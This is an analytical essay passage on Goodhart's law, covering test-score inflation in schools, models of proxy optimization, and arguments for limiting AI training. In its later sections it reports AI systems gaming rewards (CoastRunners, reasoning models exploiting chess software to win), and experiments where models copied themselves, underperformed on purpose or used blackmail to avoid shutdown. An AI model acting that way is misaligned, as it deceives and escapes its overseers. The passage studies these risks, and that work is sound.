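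To find out whether learning fell, researchers need a test that schools have little reason to prepare for. They usually use the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which the US government gives to samples of students. A National Academies panel reviewed the effects of test-based accountability, including the No Child Left Behind law, and found that average gains shrank to about 0.08 standard deviations on outside tests such as NAEP, according to Education Week (2011).

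A gain of 0.08 standard deviations would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. If scores on the schools' own tests rose three to six times as much, the gain was 0.24 to 0.48 standard deviations, and most of it was discrepancy between scores and learning. Learning still rose slightly on average, so these figures don't show net harm.

But NAEP scores can miss some kinds of harm. ASCD's *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Student Motivation and Learning* argues that high-stakes tests reduce motivation and lead more students to leave school early. Students who leave no longer take the tests, which can raise the average. If scores follow a normal distribution and the lowest-scoring 2% leave, the average among the rest rises by about 0.05 standard deviations without anyone learning more. This probably doesn't explain the gain on outside tests, which was mostly in elementary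 schools, where few children drop out, but a fuller measure of education would count the students who left.

In *A Realistic Perspective on High-Stakes Testing*, a reply in Education Next to a critical review of his book, Koretz argues that the harms of test-based accountability outweigh its benefits. He denies having called it "an unmitigated disaster". His verdict depends on how much weight people give to each effect, because average scores alone don't show a loss.

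Researchers also disagree about whether high stakes caused the inflation. *Source of Lake Wobegon* reexamines data from John Cannell, a doctor who found in the 1980s that every state using certain national tests claimed to be above average. (Every state can be above average if the average is from years earlier.) The article finds no evidence that high stakes were the cause, and reports that artificial gains were, if anything, associated with low-stakes tests. It attributes the inflation to cheating and lax security. Even *Dan Koretz's Big Con*, a hostile account of Koretz's work in Nonpartisan Education Review, accepts that score inflation is real and common.

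Comparisons between states don't easily show whether high-stakes tests cause changes in learning. *The Impact of High-Stakes Tests on Student Academic Performance*, by Amrein and Berliner, examines each state's NAEP results after the tests were introduced. It also describes the funding, size, region and demographics of the states that use them, all of which could affect the results. Standardized testing is therefore good evidence that scores can rise much faster than learning, but weak evidence that learning falls.

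### What the critics say

The best criticism of a general law comes from people who accept that Goodhart effects are common. *Constructing Goodhart*, a forum post, tries to build a simple model in which optimizing a proxy gives worse results than not optimizing at all, and finds this surprisingly hard. Adding unrelated noise of roughly constant size to the goal isn't enough, as the case of normal noise showed. The post concludes that a Goodhart effect requires much more substantive assumptions.

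The post then looks for those assumptions in the story of a Soviet factory that officials judged by the number of nails it made. The economic value of the nails depends on their number, size and strength. Adding machines affects value only through the number of nails, so the number is a good guide to how many machines to buy. But a smaller mold produces more nails by making each one smaller, so choosing a mold by the number of nails can lower their total value. The harm requires a trade-off between the proxy and something else that matters.

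Even with a trade-off, the effect of pushing the proxy depends on the starting point. A factory with a randomly chosen mold is as likely to make nails that are too big as too small. If it makes giant, useless nails, a smaller mold improves both their number and their size. The post argues that real organizations rarely start in such a position, because people quickly make any change that improves one thing without harming another. The remaining changes improve one thing at the expense of another. Pushing the proxy from that point must harm something else, though the total value can still rise at first if the factory was making too few nails.

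This would make net harm more likely when optimization starts from something that already works. The few findings of net harm in language models fit this explanation, since those models worked fairly well before training on a flawed reward, but there are too few to confirm it.

*Unpopularity of efficiency* makes a similar point about a daycare center. The post acknowledges that people who try to run one efficiently will probably leave out things they value but can't quantify. But it argues that there is no clear reason why the result would be systematically worse than if they had not aimed for efficiency. A center that ignores some of what parents value can still be better than a badly run one.

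Other critics doubt that the same proxy will dominate long enough to do so much damage. In a discussion of Commoncog's *Goodhart's Law Isn't as Useful as You Might Think*, one reader who designs metrics for a living takes the law as a warning that every metric eventually becomes useless for making decisions. Someone who expects this can replace the metric before it does much harm. Kurth-Nelson (2024), in a commentary that cites Sohl-Dickstein's essay, argues that a diverse and changing pool of agents reduces the damage from flawed proxies. Diversity helps less when everyone uses the same proxy, as schools would under a single national test.

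Sohl-Dickstein's hope that remedies for overfitting will work in institutions also has critics. In the comments on *Constructing Goodhart*, one reader calls overfitting a straightforward case of Goodhart's law with well-known remedies. The respondent agrees that overfitting fits the model but says that most of its remedies don't carry over to management problems.

### The argument from an unknown tail

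Maier and colleagues don't rely on examples from society. Their argument for general-purpose AI has eight steps:

1. A trained model almost never achieves the best possible value of its objective, because its size, data and training time are all limited.
2. Even a model that did so would miss part of what its developers want, because nobody can write human preferences down as a complete mathematical objective.
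3. A discrepancy between proxy and goal is therefore unavoidable.
4. What strong optimization does depends on the tails. To avoid the strong regime, in which the goal falls, the discrepancy must have a thinner tail than the goal.
5. Developers can't write down the goal, so they can't know the discrepancy's tail or find in advance the point where more optimization starts to lower the goal.
6. A proxy for human preferences leaves many things unconstrained, so the discrepancy can grow in many directions and is unlikely to have a thin tail. The strong regime is therefore "a plausible default".
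7. AI systems that act on their own do better at almost any objective if they keep running, gain resources and resist correction, a tendency known as instrumental convergence. Failure would therefore lead to an irreversible loss of human control.
8. Developers therefore need a limit on optimization, such as stopping early with a safety margin or restricting the model's capacity.

The first three steps are sound, but they establish only that a discrepancy exists. That discrepancy may be too small to do much harm. Falling short of the objective can also be useful. Maier and colleagues list stopping training early as one reason models miss their objective, and they also recommend it as a limit.

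The tail condition in step 4 is too strict. Suppose the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the discrepancy is independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The noise has the thicker tail, since the goal can't exceed 1. Yet the average goal among the survivors is about 0.79 at a cutoff of 5 and about 0.89 at a cutoff of 10, and it approaches 1 as the cutoff rises. This average never falls, because the hazard rate of normal noise keeps rising.

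Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems behind this step cover only specific families of distributions. Many also assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal, in which case selecting harder can't cause net harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop that assumption, but for the light-tailed distributions they study, dependence doesn't change the kind of outcome. Other forms of dependence can cause net harm, as the earlier examples showed, so the theorems leave open whether selecting harder will cause it.

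A developer who knows nothing about the tail of the discrepancy has no more reason to expect the goal to fall than to level off or keep rising. The argument for expecting net harm therefore depends on the claim in step 6 that the discrepancy can grow in many directions. This is a good reason to expect large discrepancies, but they lower the goal only if increasing them reduces something people care about. If a model's answers become more flattering without becoming less accurate or useful, a reward model that rewards flattery will score them higher, but the goal hasn't fallen.

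Maier and colleagues do have examples of systems that got a high score by failing at the task. An agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to circle endlessly and collect points instead of finishing the race. Reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1, when told to beat a strong chess program, often exploited flaws in the software to register a win. These cases show that the danger is real, but researchers report them because something went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often that happens.

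Developers also don't need a formula for the goal to notice that performance on it is falling, because they can base early stopping on human judgments of a sample of the model's output. This finds the peak only after training has passed it, so it doesn't refute the claim that nobody can locate the peak in advance. But it means developers can usually recover from a decline if it is gradual and visible.

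Developers must choose the proposed limit without knowing where the peak is. Suppose the peak could be anywhere between 10 and 1,000 units of optimization, and the goal returns to its starting value at twice the peak. A limit of 10 is always safe, but it gives up most of the possible gain if the peak is at 1,000. A limit of 100 allows net harm if the peak is below 50. To choose between these limits, developers need a rough idea of how likely each peak is, and if they know nothing about the discrepancy, they have no basis for estimating this.

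### When the system changes its users

AI systems can also change the people they serve after deployment. Maier and colleagues expect this feedback to grow as AI becomes more influential, but they leave it out of their formal argument because they consider the research too preliminary. El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrate the danger with a small simulation of a recommendation system.

In the simulation, each piece of content is a single number. The user's intrinsic preference is 0.2, and the algorithm starts at 0. After each recommendation, the user asks for a higher or lower number, and the algorithm moves in that direction. Its moves shrink over time, from a starting step size of ω to ω/t at round t. But the user also gets used to what the algorithm recommends, so the preference behind the user's answers drifts:

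current preference = (a × 0.2 + sum of recommendations so far) / (a + number of rounds)

A small value of a describes a user who is easily addicted. El-Mhamdi and Hoang set a to 50 in the proxy and 5 in the goal, so the proxy greatly underestimates addiction. They then drew 100,000 step sizes at random and scored each algorithm over 100 rounds. The correlation between proxy and goal was 0.8, but choosing by the proxy gave a very poor result:

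| Algorithm chosen | Step size ω | Proxy score M | Goal score G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest goal score | 0.31 | 56,539 | 56,539 |
| Highest proxy score | 0.19 | 61,099 | 986 |

With a step size of 0.19, the early recommendations are too low on average. A user with a = 50 keeps asking for more until the recommendations settle close to 0.2. A user with a = 5 gets used to them, and they settle at about 0.16. With a step size of 0.31, the larger early moves make up for the low start, so both users end up near 0.2.

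The simulation's measure of satisfaction makes this small error look enormous. A recommendation that misses the intrinsic preference by d scores 1/(0.00001 + d²), so a perfect recommendation scores 100,000, one that misses by 0.003 scores about 53,000, and one that misses by 0.04 scores about 620. (The published formula sums over the rounds and uses the drifting preference, but the published figures fit an average per round that uses the intrinsic preference.) With a measure that penalized small errors less, recommending 0.16 instead of 0.2 might hardly matter.

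The result also doesn't clearly show net harm. An algorithm that never adjusted anything, always recommending 0, would score about 25, and the algorithm with the highest proxy score does about 40 times better. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't report the average goal score of the 100,000 algorithms, which is needed to compare that algorithm with one chosen at random.

They built both the addiction and the tenfold error about it into the simulation, and a proxy with the right value of a would have chosen the best algorithm. They say the example isn't compelling evidence about practice, only a sign that the danger can't be excluded. More generally, a developer who tests a new algorithm only on a fixed set of past records won't discover that it changes what people want, because the users in those records can't react to it.

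### If the loss is irreversible

Maier and colleagues have a stronger argument available than the claim that a falling goal is the default. If too much optimization could cause a loss that nobody can undo, even a small chance of it may justify stopping. Let B be the benefit of further optimization if all goes well, L the loss if it goes badly, and p the probability that it goes badly. Going ahead has a positive expected value only if:

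p < B/(B + L)

If the loss is 1,000 times as large as the benefit, p must be below about 0.1%. Small risks also add up, so a developer who takes a 0.1% risk 100 times has about a 10% chance of disaster overall. This argument doesn't depend on net harm being likely, so the evidence that most experiments end without a decline doesn't refute it.

The risk of an irreversible loss is a different probability from the one in the theorems. For such a loss to happen, performance on the goal must fall, the fall must be severe, and people must fail to correct it in time. If, to use invented numbers, these have probabilities of 20%, 10% and 5%, each conditional on the ones before, the overall risk is 0.1%. The overall risk is proportional to each of these probabilities, and nobody has measured them for advanced AI systems.

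The last probability depends heavily on instrumental convergence. Maier and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which models tried to copy themselves elsewhere, deliberately underperformed or used blackmail to avoid being shut down. They also note that some philosophers dispute whether instrumental convergence is inevitable. If it is weak, people can usually stop a system and return to an earlier version, which weakens the case for a fixed limit.

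The alternative to a fixed limit is to increase optimization in small steps and measure the goal after each one. This keeps more of the benefit than a fixed limit does when performance on the goal declines gradually. It offers little protection if a system's behavior changes abruptly, as it did in some of the earlier experiments with flawed rewards, or if the system can mislead the people measuring it.
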